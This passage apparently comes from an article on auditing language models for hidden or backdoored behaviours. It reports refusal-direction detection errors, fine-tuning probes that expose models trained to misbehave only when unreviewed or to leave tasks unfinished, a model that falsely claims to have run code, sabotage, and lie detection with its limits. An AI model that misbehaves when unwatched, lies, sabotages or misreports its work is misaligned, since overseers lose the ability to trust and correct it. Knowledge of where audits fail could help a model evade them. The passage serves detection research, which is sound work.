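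Messenger tested 14 models, classifying each with cut-offs derived from the other 13. The tool got 10 right, or 71%. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy is 42% to 92%. Two of the four errors may be due more to the labels than to the tool. For example, the tool failed a Mistral chat model that was labelled safe but complied with 95% of harmful requests.

The separations were also uncertain. Messenger resampled the 16 pairs 1,000 times for each model and concept. The resulting 95% intervals had a median width of 3.36 standard deviations, and 26 of the 42 included the pass mark.

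The estimates are also biased upwards, because the tool chooses the direction and measures the separation on the same prompts. One Llama model scored 8.37, above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. If noise were equal in all 4,096 directions, two groups of 16 prompts with no real difference would appear 22.6 standard deviations apart. The untrained base models scored only 0.5 to 0.7, probably because a few high-variance directions dominate real activations and the paired prompts share much of their wording. Choosing the direction on some pairs and measuring it on others would remove this bias. Messenger instead recommends reporting the lower end of the interval, but four of the six ordinary chat models that passed would then fail.

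More prompts would not fix every error. DarkIdol, a Llama model fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, complied with 97% of them but had a separation of 5.45. The separation stayed above 4 at every layer that Messenger examined, and the model's direction had barely changed. Its activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model no longer refused the harmful ones.

The separation also looked normal for a Gemma model with refusal removed. Messenger counts it as detected because its direction differed from the original model's, with a cosine as low as 0.70 at some layers. But at the layer the tool selects, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by 15%, both within the tool's limits. Messenger didn't compare any harmless fine-tunes with their originals, so the false-positive rate of this second check is unknown.

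### Choosing prompts, steering and fine-tuning

The limits on sample size assume that the auditor draws prompts at random and only observes the model, but an auditor can do more.

Choosing prompts deliberately can raise the firing rate. Treutlein and colleagues trained two models to commit subtle sabotage. On ordinary coding data, these models committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time, but an automated agent found several examples by inventing suitable scenarios. However, *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* proves that an auditor who chooses each question after seeing earlier answers can't collect more information than the chosen questions carry. Adaptive choice therefore helps only if some prompts are more revealing than others and the auditor can find them.

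An auditor can switch on a behaviour without its trigger by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations. If the behaviour switches on when v·x is large, adding a multiple of v to an ordinary prompt's activation should switch it on. The coverage bound doesn't apply to this test, but the auditor needs v or a list of candidates that includes it.

Fine-tuning the suspect is a third option. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, published in November, start from the idea that a model learns to show a behaviour more readily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. The method works as follows:

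1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without any trigger.
2. Fine-tune the suspect on them for about 100 steps, updating only a random few per cent of the trainable parameters.
3. Measure how strongly the model now shows the behaviour on new prompts.
4. Repeat with a control model, or with examples of unrelated behaviours.

The useful range was usually 3% to 25% of the parameters, because a model learns nothing if too few are trained, and any model learns the behaviour if all of them are.

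Kane and colleagues trained five Qwen3-8B models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard attacks, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish these models from clean controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters distinguished all five from their controls. The researchers also compared the models without using clean controls, by measuring how readily each model learned each of the five behaviours. Four of the models learned their own hidden behaviour most readily, but the fifth, trained to leave tasks unfinished, did not learn that behaviour well.

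The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples that were related to the hidden behaviour but didn't match it exactly. This was a favourable test because the researchers chose models that showed their behaviour clearly. A model trained to oppose AI regulation might learn related opinions faster only because it is familiar with the topic. A model with harmless fine-tuning on the same topic would therefore be a better control than the original model.

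The most realistic test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Earlier researchers had found this behaviour only through a large search over prompts. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters produced 64% of the score achieved by training all of them. For two behaviours the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%.

This method can reveal a behaviour without its trigger, but the auditor has to suspect the behaviour first, and the method doesn't recover the trigger. Kane and colleagues didn't measure false-positive or false-negative rates. An auditor would therefore need to do the same calibration here, using harmless fine-tunes to set the cut-off and planted behaviours of varying strength to measure power.

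To measure whether a model seeks high scores from its graders, OpenAI fine-tunes two copies of the model on documents that imply opposite grader preferences, then compares how the copies behave.

### How much access, data and compute help

An auditor who can't get activations may be able to run more prompts instead. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured this trade-off by training small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit.

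More queries and larger networks did more than access to a classifier's internals to improve estimates of whether it treats two groups differently. Access to internals mattered most for detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final prediction detected this no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries.

The third audit, lie detection, is closest to an activation audit. Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each transcript was labelled as honest or as a lie that the model had been instructed to tell.

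| Access | Transcripts | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text and word probabilities | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer as well | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer as well | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer therefore helped more than having 30 times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a network 25 times larger added at most 0.035. An auditor might reasonably ask for one late layer before asking for all of them. Mistral was an exception because it also gained from deeper layers.

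These results apply only to the kind of lie in the training data. With all the layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds of lies. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one, detection was near chance in Llama and Mistral. More transcripts usually slightly worsened detection of other kinds of lies, perhaps because the networks learned details specific to the training lies. Similarly, an auditor who plants only one kind of behaviour could report a detection limit that doesn't hold for others.
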